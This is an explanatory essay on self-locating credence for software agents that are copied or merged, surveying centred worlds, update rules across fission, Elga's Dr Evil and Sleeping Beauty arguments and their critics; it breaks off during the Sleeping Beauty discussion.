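# Self-locating credence for AI agents that are copied or merged

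## What self-locating credence is, and why copying disturbs it

A self-locating credence is a degree of belief, from 0 to 1, about who, where or when one is, rather than about what the world is like. Suppose an operator pauses a software agent on server A, copies its complete state to server B and starts both runs. Both runs have the same memories and instructions, and both then receive the same message, which tells them about the copying and fully describes the arrangement, including the servers' serial numbers. Each run can know everything about the two servers and still not know which copy it is. How confident should it be that it is the one on server A?

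The question applies whether or not the program is conscious. The program only needs an internal state that functions as a degree of confidence, rising and falling with the evidence and guiding what the agent does. Philosophers have asked the same question about people for decades, using amnesiacs, teleporters and brains in vats instead of servers, and their answers conflict.

### Centres and centred worlds

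Most of this work uses a framework that David Lewis set out in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (1979) with a story about two gods. The gods know exactly which possible world, or complete way for things to be, they live in. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is. Since they already know every truth about their world, Lewis concluded that what they lack cannot be another truth about it. The two runs on the two servers are in much the same position.

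An uncentred proposition, such as "the operator made one copy", has the same truth value for everyone in a world. "I am on server B", however, is true for one run and false for the other, although they share a world. To represent claims like this, Lewis took up W. V. Quine's example of a cat that is running from a dog and wants to get onto a roof. In a world with two similar cats, one on a roof and one in a dog's jaws, the cat would seem both to want and to fear that same world. Quine therefore paired each world with a marked point in space and time. Lewis suggested marking an inhabitant instead, in case two cats could occupy one place at once. The result is a centred world, a possible world with one centre marked as "me, now". Meacham (2010), in *Unravelling the Tangled Web*, makes the time explicit by treating a centred world as a triple of world, time and individual. This form is convenient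 for copies, so a centre will mean a particular agent at a particular time in a particular world.

The agent's credence is then distributed over centred worlds instead of worlds. Its degree of belief in "I am on server B" is the total probability of the centred worlds in which the marked individual is on server B. Lewis thought decision theory would need very little alteration: "All else is just as before." He seems to have been right about the mathematics at a single moment. *De Se Beliefs and Centred Uncertainty* (Milano 2018) likewise finds that probabilities over centred worlds need no technical change to probability theory.

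The extra detail matters for action. Lewis took John Perry's case of Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac lost in a library, and added a choice of staircase. The way out is down if Lingens is the amnesiac at Stanford, and up if he is another amnesiac at Harvard's Widener Library. Suppose both men go down. That is good for Lingens if he is the man at Stanford and bad if he is the man at Widener, but both outcomes occur in the same world. A theory of choice that distinguished only between worlds would have to give them the same value.

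### Where conditionalization breaks down

Beliefs also have to change, and here the trouble starts. The standard rule is conditionalization. When an agent learns E and nothing else, its new credence in any claim A should equal its old credence in A given E:

P_new(A) = P_old(A and E) / P_old(E), provided that P_old(E) is above 0.

The rule removes every possibility that E excludes and scales up the credences in the rest until they sum to 1. A credence of 0 or 1 can therefore never change. This is harmless for a question like the atomic number of lead, because the answer does not change while one investigates.

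The day of the week changes, so an agent that is certain on Sunday evening that it is Sunday should be certain a few hours later that it is Monday, even though it has made no mistake and forgotten nothing. Conditionalization cannot produce this change. If the new evidence is a reliable clock showing Monday, the agent's old credence in that evidence was 0, so the formula divides by zero. If the evidence fits either day, like the hum of a fan, the formula leaves the agent certain that it is still Sunday. Meacham makes the point with the example of a person watching an accurate clock. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022), Lewis later acknowledged the difficulty in a footnote, and there is now a general consensus that the rule needs to be amended or supplemented.

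Copying adds a further problem, because it creates a new possibility, and an agent can't arrive at a new possibility by ruling out old ones. Before the operator copies it, the agent is certain that it is the run on server A, because there is no other run. Afterwards, it might be the run on server B. This can happen even if the agent has learned nothing about the world that it did not foresee. Schwarz, in the collected *Posts on: Self Location*, describes someone who will split overnight into two people, one waking on Mars and one on Venus: "There is just one possibility for the world, but two possibilities for you."

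*Belief update across fission* (Schwarz 2015) shows a problem with repairing conditionalization by applying it only to uncentred propositions. Under this repair, the agent first updates its view of the world on whatever the evidence reveals about the world, then works out where in that world it could be. In a version of Schwarz's example adapted to the servers, the agent gives credence 1/2 to the operator's running it on both A and B, 1/4 to A alone and 1/4 to B alone. It wakes and sees that it is on A. This reveals only one thing about the world as a whole, that some run is on A, so it excludes only "B alone". The remaining 1/2 and 1/4 scale up to 2/3 and 1/3, and the agent becomes more confident that there are two runs. It would also have reached 2/3 by seeing B. Schwarz's own version concerns the Everett interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every possible outcome of a measurement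 occurs on some branch of the universe. Under the repaired rule, a physicist could grow ever more confident in that interpretation by making measurements, whatever they showed. Schwarz considers this irrational. The problem arises because the rule ignores the agent's evidence that it is itself the one seeing A.

### Successors and predecessors

A better repair starts by asking which later state (the successor) inherits beliefs from which earlier one (the predecessor). Schwarz argues that this question can be kept separate from the old dispute over whether a person survives teleportation. An engineer designing intelligent amoebae that regularly divide would need a rule for what the daughter cells should believe, whether or not either daughter is the same amoeba as the parent. Meacham also leaves the exact relation open, but he adopts a default for working through cases. Ordinarily, an agent's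 successor is the same individual a moment later. When an agent splits (fission), each resulting agent is a successor of the original, and when agents merge (fusion), the single resulting agent has each of the earlier ones as a predecessor.

Once successors are defined, the agent updates by first moving the probability of each centred world to that world's successor and then conditioning on the new evidence. In Schwarz's example, an agent divides its credence 5:4:1 among three centred worlds. If the new evidence rules out the third world's successor, the agent then divides its credence 5:4 between the other two successors. This solves the Sunday problem, because the agent's certainty that it is Sunday becomes certainty that it is Monday before the agent conditions.

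How far to shift depends on what the earlier state expected, and an inner sense of elapsed time has no special weight. In the blog post *Belief update*, Schwarz imagines a patient about to enter a coma who is 90% confident of waking after a week and 10% confident of waking after a day. The patient also knows that, either way, it will feel on waking as if only a day or two has passed. Since the feeling would come either way, the patient should disregard it and stay 90% confident that a week has passed. A rule that based the shift on the feeling would leave the patient confident that only a day had passed. A program that an operator pauses and later resumes is in a similar position if its internal clock stops during the pause.

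Even this rule gives credences that add up to more than 1 when an agent splits. In Meacham's version, the agent's new credence in a claim equals its old credence that it was a predecessor of someone for whom the claim would be true. Before the copying, the agent was certain that it was a predecessor of both the run on A and the run on B. It now gets credence 1 in being each of them, a total of 2, which no probability assignment allows. Some further step has to scale these credences down.

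### Carrying beliefs forward or starting afresh

The rules so far all carry old beliefs forward. Meacham calls them sequential rules and contrasts them with rules that start from an ur-prior, a probability assignment made before any evidence. Under an ur-prior rule, the agent ignores yesterday's credences and conditions the ur-prior on all the evidence it has now. The ur-prior gives some probability to its being Sunday and some to its being Monday, so the agent's credence that it is Monday doesn't get stuck at zero, and on Monday the agent can conclude from its evidence that it is Monday.

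Meacham observes that this makes ur-prior rules easy to apply to strange events, since they need no step-by-step continuity. But without further constraints on the ur-prior, it is harder for these rules to capture intuitions about how one state of belief should develop from the last. The results then depend heavily on how the ur-prior is spread over centres, and there may be no right way to spread it. *Questioning Self-Location*, a short piece from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, holds that in many of the cases where physicists rely on self-locating credences, no way of assigning them is rationally compelling.

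The two families can give sharply different answers about a copy. In a case from Schwarz (2025), in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, you spend the week building a duplicate of your brain in a vat and activate it on Friday. The duplicate has the same experiences and apparent memories as you. If only your evidence on Friday counts, and it favours neither location, you should now be about 50% confident that you are the brain in the vat. Schwarz thinks you should stay confident that you are the builder, because you knew on Monday that the duplicate would exist by Friday and so learned nothing new when you activated it. He adds that the evidence-only policy makes some very odd projects worthwhile. For example, someone with a lump in the neck that might be cancer could arrange for a hundred duplicates of themselves, each with a harmless cyst, and afterwards be reassured that the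 lump is probably harmless.

A defender of ur-priors can answer that the builder has lost information, and that losing information tends to leave anyone worse off. Schwarz replies that nothing forces the loss, because the builder could have kept the old belief. His verdict does seem to require that the brain in the vat is a newcomer and not one of the builder's successors. The server case is less clear. If only the run on A is the original agent's successor, a carry-forward rule lets that run stay certain of where it is. If both runs are successors, the rule must divide the old certainty between the two locations. So the rule does not settle what a copied program should believe until someone decides which later runs count as its successors.

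### Linear centred probability

The simplest view of copying treats credence over one's location as an ordinary probability that adds up copy by copy. "Linear centred probability" is a working label for that view and not an established term; the nearest phrase in the literature is Milano's "centred probability". The view combines three claims:

1. Credences over centres add. The credence that one is A or B is the credence that one is A plus the credence that one is B.
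2. Copies in the same world with the same evidence get equal weight.
3. After a merger, the single remaining agent's credence in any claim is a weighted average of the credences that its predecessors would have held, given the same new evidence.

The table applies them to an agent that has lost track of the day but knows exactly which world it is in, including that the operator has started three runs. The figures in the last row are invented.

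| Claim | Copy A | Copy B | Copy C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight: credence in being this copy | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | sums to 1 |
| Addition: credence in being A or B | 1/3 | 1/3 | not counted | 2/3 |
| Weighted average: credence that today is Monday | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 after an equal-weight merger |

One can accept any of these claims without the others. The first is Lewis's totalling of regions, and it would hold even if the three copies had credences of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The second is the principle of indifference between copies, which does not cover mergers. The third does not fix the weights. With weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, for example, the merged agent's credence in Monday would be 0.675. Meacham's own rule for mergers also allows any weights between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. Someone who prefers ur-priors could accept the first two claims and drop the third, arguing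 that a merged agent should base its credences on its evidence and not on its predecessors' opinions.

Giving equal weight to the centres within a world also leaves open how much weight the world should get. Suppose the agent starts with credence 1/2 in a world where it ends up as a single run and 1/2 in a world where it ends up as three, and its evidence afterwards is the same in every case. Schwarz's 2015 paper describes two ways to proceed. The agent can divide each world's probability among its centres, so that the single run gets 1/2 and each of the three gets 1/6. Or it can give every centre the whole probability of its world and then scale everything down to total 1, so that each of the four centres gets 1/4 and the world with three runs rises from 1/2 to 3/4. Only the second procedure gives a world more credence for containing more copies, which is the point halfers and thirders dispute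 in the Sleeping Beauty problem.

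## An agent copied once: Dr Evil and his duplicate

Suppose the operator makes exactly one copy and both runs know it. There is then only one world to weigh, so the two procedures for weighing worlds agree, and each run gets credence 1/2 in being the one on server A. This result assumes that copies in the same world deserve equal weight. *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (Elga, 2004) gives the best-known argument for that assumption.

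Dr Evil is about to destroy the Earth from an impregnable battlestation on the moon when he receives a message from the Philosophy Defense Force. The Force has created a duplicate of him, "Dup", inside a replica of the battlestation. Dup is reading the same message, and his experiences are always indistinguishable from Dr Evil's. The Force will treat Dup well if he surrenders within ten minutes and torture him otherwise. Dr Evil knows that the Force never sends false or misleading messages.

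Elga thinks that once Dr Evil has read the message, he should be exactly as confident that he is Dup as that he is Dr Evil, and should surrender to avoid the risk of torture. Elga rejects the argument that Dr Evil can ignore the threat because he was certain a minute ago that he was Dr Evil and doesn't care what happens to duplicates. On that argument, a duplicate who shares his certainty is just unlucky.

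### Why memory does not settle the matter

Elga argues that Dr Evil's memories of growing up as Dr Evil are not good evidence that he is Dr Evil. He compares the case to that of O'Leary, who is locked in the trunk of his car overnight. O'Leary knows that he will wake briefly at 1:00 and again at 2:00, and that by 2:00 he will have forgotten the first waking. When he wakes at 1:00, he remembers no earlier waking, but he would remember none at 2:00 either, so the lack of a memory is not evidence of which time it is.

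Dr Evil's memories are accurate records of what happened to Dr Evil, so he can still believe that someone had the childhood he remembers. But he can't infer that it was his own, because Dup has the same memories.

Elga's general principle, Indifference, is that similar centred worlds deserve equal credence. Two centred worlds are similar if they belong to the same possible world and the marked individuals are in subjectively indistinguishable states. Without the same-world condition, you would have to think it as likely as not that you are a brain in a vat in some other possible world where a brain has experiences like yours. Elga rejects that stronger claim as absurd.

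Elga admits some discomfort with the principle he does endorse. Dr Evil could have protected himself in advance by filling the battlestation with brains in vats, each in a state matching his own and due to be tortured if it surrendered. With 100 of them, he would be about 98% confident on reading the message that he was one of the brains, and he would refuse to surrender. The Force could respond with thousands of brains of its own, and Dr Evil could respond with millions.

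### From a coin toss to one half

Elga argues from a simpler case, Duplication, in which researchers copy Al while he sleeps. Al knows the plan in advance, and the next morning he and the duplicate wake in indistinguishable states. To show that Al should divide his credence equally between being Al and being the duplicate, Elga adds a second case, Toss and Duplication. The researchers toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads, then copy Al whichever way it lands. Since the coin doesn't affect the copying, Al's credence that he is Al should be the same in both cases.

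Al now has four possibilities to consider on waking: heads or tails, and Al or the duplicate. Elga makes three claims about his credences.

1. P(heads) = 0.1. Al knew the chance the night before and has learned nothing relevant since.
2. P(heads, given that I am Al) = 0.1. The copying goes the same way on either outcome, so who he is has no bearing on the toss.
3. P(heads, given that either the coin landed heads and I am Al, or it landed tails and I am the duplicate) = 0.1.

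In both claim 2 and claim 3, the credence in "heads and Al" divided by a larger total equals 0.1, so the two totals must be equal. "Tails and Al" therefore has the same credence as "tails and duplicate". By claim 1 these credences add up to 0.9, so each is 0.45. By claim 2, the credence in "heads and Al" is then 0.05, which leaves 0.05 for "heads and duplicate".

| | I am Al | I am the duplicate | Total |
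|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Tails | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| Total | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The argument depends almost entirely on the third claim, which Elga calls controversial. He defends it with a third case, Coma. The researchers toss the coin and copy Al as before, but they let only one person wake up: Al if the coin lands heads, the duplicate if it lands tails. Whoever wakes knows immediately that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate. This is the condition in claim 3, so Elga only has to show that this person should give heads a credence of 10%.

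Elga's reason is that Al was always certain that someone would wake up in this state, however the coin landed, so waking gives him no evidence about the coin. If he should instead trust his memories of being Al, he ought to conclude that he is Al and that the coin landed heads. But Al could have predicted the night before that whoever woke would reach this conclusion, even though the chance of heads was only 10%. Elga also rejects the compromise that the memories raise his credence in heads slightly above 10%.

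An appendix extends the argument to an agent who is uncertain about many other things, by applying the same steps to its credences conditional on being one of two particular copies. The argument also applies to uncertainty about what time it is, so it covers the O'Leary case.

### The charge of circularity

Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2022), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, accept the first two claims but object to the third. In their view, Al has both lost and gained information by the time he wakes in Coma. He is no longer certain who he is, and his identity is now perfectly correlated with the coin. If he thinks he is probably Al, his confidence that the coin landed heads should therefore rise above 10%.

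Let p be the credence in being Al that he would have in Toss and Duplication, where both people wake. By Bayes' theorem, his credence in heads on waking in Coma should be:

0.1p / (0.1p + 0.9(1 − p))

This equals 0.1 only if p is 1/2. If p is 0.9, it equals 0.5. Azhar and colleagues conclude that Elga has assumed what he set out to prove, and they show that Al can start from any value of p without contradicting himself. They accept 1/2 as a reasonable default for someone with no reason to favour either identity, but they object to Elga presenting it as a deduction. They also agree that Dr Evil should surrender, provided that he fears torture more than he enjoys his plans.

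The formula is correct, but calling Elga's argument "circular" seems too strong. Claim 3 does hold only when p is 1/2, but that is Elga's own derivation run backwards, and the premises of any valid argument suffice for its conclusion. The argument would be circular if nobody could have a reason to accept claim 3 without already accepting Indifference. Elga does offer such a reason, which is that Al knows the chance of heads and should keep his credence in heads equal to it. Azhar and colleagues have shown that this reason is open to dispute. The new evidence will seem irrelevant to the coin to someone who describes it as "a person in this state has woken up", but quite relevant to someone who describes it as "I have woken up" and thinks he is probably Al.

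Their calculation also shows a problem with unequal weights. With p at 0.9, Al knows in advance that whoever wakes in Coma will be 50% confident in an outcome whose chance was 10%. With p at 1, whoever wakes will be certain of heads. A carry-forward rule that counts only the original Al as a successor gives this second result. Its defender has to say that the duplicate, who wakes nine times in ten, is just unlucky.

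### Unknown odds and infinitely many copies

Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, raises a different objection to the coin argument, based on the distinction between risk, where there is good reason to assign a particular probability, and uncertainty, where there isn't. Al's coin was a matter of risk when he went to sleep. Whether he is Al or the duplicate is uncertain, and in Azhar and colleagues' summary, the coin in Coma becomes uncertain too because it is now tied to his identity. Perhaps he should then have a range of credences in heads rather than a single one. Weatherson writes that indifference principles in general "trivialise" the achievement of getting from uncertainty to risk.

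Darren Bradley defended Elga's principle against Weatherson in a chapter of his doctoral thesis and in a 2011 paper. Elga's remarks about Coma also supply part of an answer. On Weatherson's suggestion, Al knows the chance of heads and knows that someone will wake whichever way the coin lands, yet he plans to replace his 10% credence in heads with a range of credences when he wakes. If it was odd for him to plan to become more confident of heads, it seems nearly as odd for him to plan to lose his opinion.

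The principle also has trouble with some unusual sets of copies. In one of Weatherson's cases, Dr Evil puts a thousand Dakotas in a thousand cells whose colours run gradually round the colour circle, from green through blue, red and yellow back to green. No Dakota can distinguish her cell from the next one, so under indifference she must consider any two neighbouring cells equally likely to be hers. It follows, cell by cell, that a Dakota looking at a green wall must think she is just as likely to be in the red cell as in a green one. The problem arises only when the copies' evidence does not match exactly, and Weatherson suggests avoiding it by counting two predicaments as similar only if they are indistinguishable from exactly the same predicaments.

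The principle has more trouble with infinitely many copies. If Morgan has a duplicate for every whole number and must give equal credence to being each one, each credence must be 0, although she is certain to be one of them. Weatherson then makes the duplicates immortal and has Dr Evil wipe their memories every fifty years. Morgan's left leg now bears her serial number and her right leg the number of wipes, both in invisible ink. Whatever the left number is, only finitely many right numbers are no larger than it and infinitely many are larger, so she should be certain that the right number is larger. The same reasoning, starting with the right number, implies that she should be certain that the left one is larger. Weatherson counts this as good evidence against the principle but not as a refutation, because some probability theorists, notably Bruno de Finetti, had already given up the rule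 of probability that the principle breaks. An operator could make only finitely many copies, so the finite version of the principle is enough for those cases.

### Adlam's case against any privileged answer

In *Against Self-Location*, Adlam (2024) rejects more than one step of the argument. She holds that no way of dividing credence between being Dr Evil and being Dup is rationally compelling, and that the only constraint, if there is one, is consistency with the laws of probability.

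She first distinguishes two kinds of self-locating uncertainty. A person who wakes without an alarm and wonders what time it is has *superficially* self-locating uncertainty. In each possible world that person wakes at just one time that morning, so the candidate times belong to different worlds. A physical process, the biology of sleep, determines the waking time, and sensible credences reflect what the person knows about that process. Dr Evil's uncertainty is *pure*. Both candidates exist in the same world, and no process placed him in one body or the other.

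A small change can turn pure uncertainty into the superficial kind. Adlam imagines two copies of a woman, one with her hair dyed blue and the other green, who have not yet seen their hair. If one dye makes the eyes sting and neither copy knows which, then the copy with sore eyes can find out her hair color by learning which dye stings, which is an ordinary question about the world. Adlam thinks nearly all everyday uncertainty about location is like this, and that people wrongly apply the intuitions they form there to pure cases.

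Adlam argues that practical reasons can't favour one way of dividing credence, because the credences would only record the agent's goals. In one example, five copies receive the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10 at random and spend a year in comas, each fed in proportion to her number. On waking, each bets on her number before she can notice how heavy she is. If the aim is to maximise the total winnings of all five, everyone should bet on 1, because two of them will be right. If the copies instead value winnings in proportion to the winner's mass, and the copy with the number 10 ends up more than twice as heavy as a copy with the number 1, everyone should bet on 10. In general, if copy i's winnings count with weight c_i, the copies should act as if the credence in being copy i were c_i divided by the sum of all the weights.

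Deciding to maximise one's winnings doesn't settle how to bet on an ordinary coin, because one still has to find out whether it is fair. Adlam argues that with pure self-locating bets, there is nothing further to find out once the goal is fixed. In an example from her piece for the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, one of seven duplicates will die shortly after the experiment. A bettor might reasonably ignore the winnings of the one who will die, and would then act as if certain of not being that duplicate.

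Choices depend on credence multiplied by value, so bets alone don't reveal what an agent believes. A copy that thinks all five positions are equally likely, but weights each copy's winnings by its mass, bets exactly like a copy that thinks it is probably heavy and values everyone's winnings equally. Adlam's examples therefore show that betting can't single out equal credence, but there may still be a reason for equal credence that doesn't depend on the agent's goals.

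### Bertrand's paradox

The usual reason of that kind is the general principle of indifference, which says to treat possibilities as equally likely when no evidence distinguishes them. Adlam replies with Bertrand's paradox, which is that the answer depends on how one divides up the possibilities. Suppose someone drops a needle on a wooden floor and wants to know how likely it is to cross a crack between the boards. Treating all angles as equally likely gives a different answer from treating all vertical distances between the needle's two ends as equally likely. People resolve the conflict by looking at how the needle falls, and they can test the result. A pure case has no such process to look at. One could give equal credence to each person or to each kilogram of person, and Adlam sees no way to show that the first is correct.

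David Builes probably has the best reply. His version of the principle applies to maximally specific centres, so it comes with its own division. Adlam answers that one could just as well adopt a principle that always treats the six faces of a die equally, and it would fail for loaded dice. But the comparison seems to favour Builes. Loading a die gives a reason to expect one face more than another, while a heavy copy's extra kilograms do not give her extra predicaments to be in. Once the world is fixed, a centre is already the most detailed answer to where one is.

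Builes adds that none of the usual reasons for preferring a hypothesis, such as its simplicity, could favour one copy over the other. Adlam agrees but draws the opposite conclusion, that credences are unconstrained, because no reason could ever bear on the matter, whereas with a fair die there are reasons and they balance. Builes also notes that a copy that leans towards thinking it is the original knows that its twin does the same, so two agents with identical evidence are bound to disagree about which of them is the original. Adlam replies that this is a fault only if the evidence supports a single correct answer, which is the point in dispute.

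Elga's argument through Coma is harder for Adlam to set aside, because it doesn't start from a general principle of indifference. She responds that Coma changes the kind of uncertainty. With only one person awake, the two remaining possibilities belong to different worlds, and the coin fixes the credences. In Toss and Duplication, the uncertainty about identity is purely self-locating. So a conditional credence in Toss and Duplication need not match what the agent should believe on learning the condition, and claim 3 does not follow.

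### Whether such probabilities exist at all

Adlam lets Dr Evil choose any consistent credence. In *The Validity of Self-Locating Probabilities*, dadadarren, a user of the discussion forum LessWrong, argues that there is no probability for him to assign. In the post's example, a scientist clones you in your sleep, memories included, and in the morning you ask how likely it is that you are the original. If someone had picked one of the two people at random, the chance of picking the original would be 1/2, but nobody did. On this view, "I" refers directly to whoever is having the experience, and treating it as a random draw adds an assumption, so the reasonable answer is "I don't know". Repeating the experiment every night wouldn't help, because nothing would make the share of nights on which you were the original approach any particular figure.

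Commenters pointed out that after ten nights in which everyone takes part, there are 1,024 people, and 672 of them have been the original on four, five or six nights. The post's author replied that this counts people from the outside and doesn't show which tally will be yours. That is true, but several commenters were using "probability" to mean a summary of what someone knows, which doesn't require any process to have chosen that person.

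In one commenter's example, the scientist puts the original in a blue room and the clone in a red room with probability 2/3, and otherwise swaps them. On waking in a blue room, the commenter would be 2/3 confident of being the original. The example can be extended by having a fair coin decide the rooms and both people wake in the dark. If you turn on the light and see blue, whether you are the original depends only on how the coin landed, so 1/2 looks right, and the same goes for red. It would then be strange to be 90% confident in the dark that you are the original, knowing that you will drop to 50% whichever color you see. If you keep the 90% instead, seeing blue makes you 90% confident that the coin landed one way, and seeing red would have made you 90% confident that it landed the other way.

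Adlam's treatment of Coma suggests she would respond that the credence in the dark is pure and the credence in the light is superficial, so the first need not constrain the second. This is consistent, but it suspends conditionalization just when a copy learns something about its surroundings. A copy that answers "I don't know" in the dark avoids the clash because it gives no figure, but it then has no credence to update when the light comes on.

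### Discounting deceived copies

Some philosophers want unequal weights for a different reason. Cosmologists take seriously the idea that the universe contains enormous numbers of Boltzmann brains, which form by chance, exist for a moment and have random experiences. If most of the observers with your evidence are Boltzmann brains, Indifference seems to imply that you are probably one.

In *Why I Am Not a Boltzmann Brain*, Dogramaci and Schoenfield (2025) argued that evidence for zillions of such duplicates does not confirm that you are one of them. They also argued that indifference has absurd consequences, but they gave up much of that case in a later draft with Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability*. There they say that John Pittard and a philosopher named Hughes have convinced them that two of the earlier arguments rest on questionable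 assumptions. The remaining argument yields only the sceptical result that everyone expected anyway.

The draft therefore treats the sceptical threat itself as the reason to look for an alternative to indifference, using a version of the threat that it credits to a 2025 paper by Elga. Someone who accepts indifference and has strong evidence for such a cosmology can't hold both that the cosmology is correct and that they are an ordinary person. They can either reject what the science supports or conclude that they are massively hallucinating, in which case they also have little reason to trust the cosmology.

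The criticised principle gives any two centres in a world the same ur-prior probability, even if their experiences differ. Elga's 2004 principle is narrower and applies only to copies with matching evidence. It causes fewer problems, because an agent can satisfy it and still start out extremely confident that nobody else has the same experiences.

Dogramaci and colleagues examine a bias against deceived centres as an alternative to indifference. All undeceived centres in a world get the same probability, and each deceived centre gets that probability multiplied by a discount factor between 0 and 1. The bias is appealing partly because many accounts of why people may trust their senses only justify trust in oneself. For instance, even if you must trust your own experience to inquire into anything, it doesn't follow that you must trust everyone else's.

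The drawback appears in a case with a fair coin. On Monday, the only person is in a green room and is not deceived about its color. That person dies at the end of the day, and someone tosses the coin. If it lands tails, a new person exists on Tuesday in a green room. If it lands heads, the new person is in a white room under green light and is deceived about its color. Nobody else ever exists.

Suppose the discount factor is 0.1 and the undeceived person on Monday has weight 1 if the coin will land tails. Anyone who knows it is Monday should give a future toss of a fair coin even odds, so Monday with heads also has weight 1. Tuesday with tails involves no deception and also has weight 1, while Tuesday with heads has weight 0.1. The weights total 3.1, of which heads has 1.1, so the ur-prior probability that a fair coin lands heads is 1.1/3.1, or about 0.35.

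Dogramaci and colleagues consider two ways of restoring the credence in heads to 1/2. The first sets the credence in each outcome to 1/2, then applies the discount within each outcome. The second adds a "null centre" to a world, representing the possibility that the world is actual and you never exist in it. The table shows all three distributions.

| | Monday, heads | Tuesday, heads (deceived) | Monday, tails | Tuesday, tails | You never exist | Heads overall | Heads, given Monday |
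|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.323 | 0.032 | 0.323 | 0.323 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Each outcome fixed at 1/2 | 0.455 | 0.045 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Null centre added | 0.250 | 0.025 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.225 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The first correction moves the problem to Monday. If the rooms had different colours on the two days, a person who could tell it was Monday would be 65% confident that a fair coin not yet tossed would land heads. The null centre avoids this only until you take into account that you exist. You then remove the 0.225 and scale up the rest, which returns heads to 0.35. With a discount factor of 0, the case has the structure of the Sleeping Beauty problem, where the same trade-off arises without any bias.

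Bias also makes some changes of mind predictable. Suppose your eyes are closed, you know the wall will look red when you open them, and you are 1% confident that trick lighting will be the cause. Once you look, you give the possibility that you are deceived a tenth of its earlier weight. Just opening your eyes therefore lowers your credence in trick lighting to about 0.1%, even though you saw exactly what you expected.

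One remedy is to discount a person's whole life if deception occurs anywhere in it. But suppose that Harry and Sally wake with their eyes closed, before a fair coin is tossed. If it lands heads, both will die. If it lands tails, both will live and Harry will hallucinate. The remedy gives Harry's early moments less weight if the coin will land tails, so with the same discount it implies that both should be about 65% confident, before the toss, that they will die.

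There is also no agreed account of who counts as deceived. If anyone whose experience misrepresents the world is deceived, a person who knowingly shines red light on a white wall may end up confident that the wall is red. If the deceived are those whose *rational* beliefs are mostly false, the definition is circular, because the discount is supposed to help determine which beliefs are rational. Dogramaci and colleagues say they have no satisfying proposal, and they present the bias view as an option whose problems they leave unresolved.

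### Equal weight within one world

If Dup counts as deceived, a discount factor of 0.1 makes Dr Evil 10/11 (about 91%) confident that he is the real one. It is unclear whether Dup does count, since after reading the message he knows as much about his situation as Dr Evil does. The two runs on the servers are an easier case because the message they receive is true and neither of them is deceived about anything. The bias view therefore gives each of them a credence of 1/2, just as Indifference does.

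A run can still give 0.9 to being on server A without contradicting itself. Elga's argument shows the problem this would create if the operator then used a coin to decide which run to keep. If the run updated by conditionalization, finding itself still running would move its credence about the coin away from the known chance. To keep its credence at the chance, it would have to give up conditionalization for this kind of evidence. Only equal weights let it match the chance and still conditionalize. This is a strong reason to start from 1/2, but not a proof. It applies to finitely many copies with exactly matching evidence, when the rule for carrying beliefs forward treats all of them as successors. It doesn't bear on how probable the world with two runs was in the first place.

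## A copy made only if a coin lands tails

Suppose the operator now tosses a fair coin to decide whether to copy the agent. If the coin lands heads, the agent wakes as a single run on server A. If it lands tails, it wakes as two runs, one on A and one on B. The agent knows the plan, and at first no run can tell which server it is on. How confident should a run be that the coin landed heads? Equal credence between copies splits a run's credence in tails evenly between A and B, but it doesn't determine how large that credence should be.

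Most work on this question is about a person who forgets, rather than one who is copied. *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (Elga 2000) describes researchers who put a person, known to philosophers as Sleeping Beauty, to sleep for two days and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her briefly on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday. After each waking, they give her a drug that makes her forget it. She knows all this in advance. The problem is how confident she should be, when she wakes, that the coin landed heads. Thirders say 1/3 and halfers say 1/2.

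### Forgetting and copying

Schwarz replaces the drug with a teleporter. Fred lives on the planet Sunday, which has two moons, Monday and Tuesday. While he sleeps, a machine scans and destroys his body and sends a signal to Monday, where he is rebuilt from local matter. If a fair coin lands tails, the signal also goes to Tuesday, and a second Fred wakes there.

| | Sleeping Beauty | Fred |
|---|---|---|
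| Heads | one waking, on Monday | one successor, on the moon Monday |
| Tails | two wakings, on Monday and Tuesday | two successors, one on each moon |
| What tails destroys | the memory of Monday's waking | nothing Fred knew |
| Tuesday, if heads | Beauty is there, asleep | nobody is there |

Both cases leave the same three possibilities on waking: heads and Monday (H1), tails and Monday (T1), and tails and Tuesday (T2). But unlike Fred's successors, who remember everything he knew, Beauty may have lost information by the time she wakes, so a rule designed for agents with perfect memory may not suit her. The last row of the table also matters, because some arguments for 1/3 start by treating "heads and Tuesday" as a situation Beauty might have been in.

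### The argument for one third

Elga's argument has two steps. If Beauty learned that the coin had landed tails, she would know only that she was in T1 or T2. By indifference within a world, she should consider them equally likely. So she should already give them equal credence before she learns how the coin landed (P(T1) = P(T2)).

In the other step, Elga argues that the timing of the coin toss should not affect Beauty's credence. The researchers have to wake her on Monday either way, so they could toss the coin after that waking. If they do, and she learns that it is Monday, her credence in heads should be 1/2, because nobody has tossed the fair coin yet. So P(H1) = P(T1). All three credences are equal and sum to 1, so each is 1/3.

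The same argument works for the servers if the operator starts the run on A, then tosses the coin, and starts a saved copy on B only if the coin lands tails. If tails produces N runs instead of two, there are N + 1 equally likely possibilities, and the credence in heads is 1/(N + 1).

A quicker argument for 1/3 counts wakings. In 1,000 repetitions of the experiment, Beauty would wake about 500 times after heads and 1,000 times after tails, so about a third of wakings follow heads. A halfer can answer that heads still comes up in half of the repetitions, so the count doesn't settle whether Beauty should reason as if she were in a random waking or in a random repetition.

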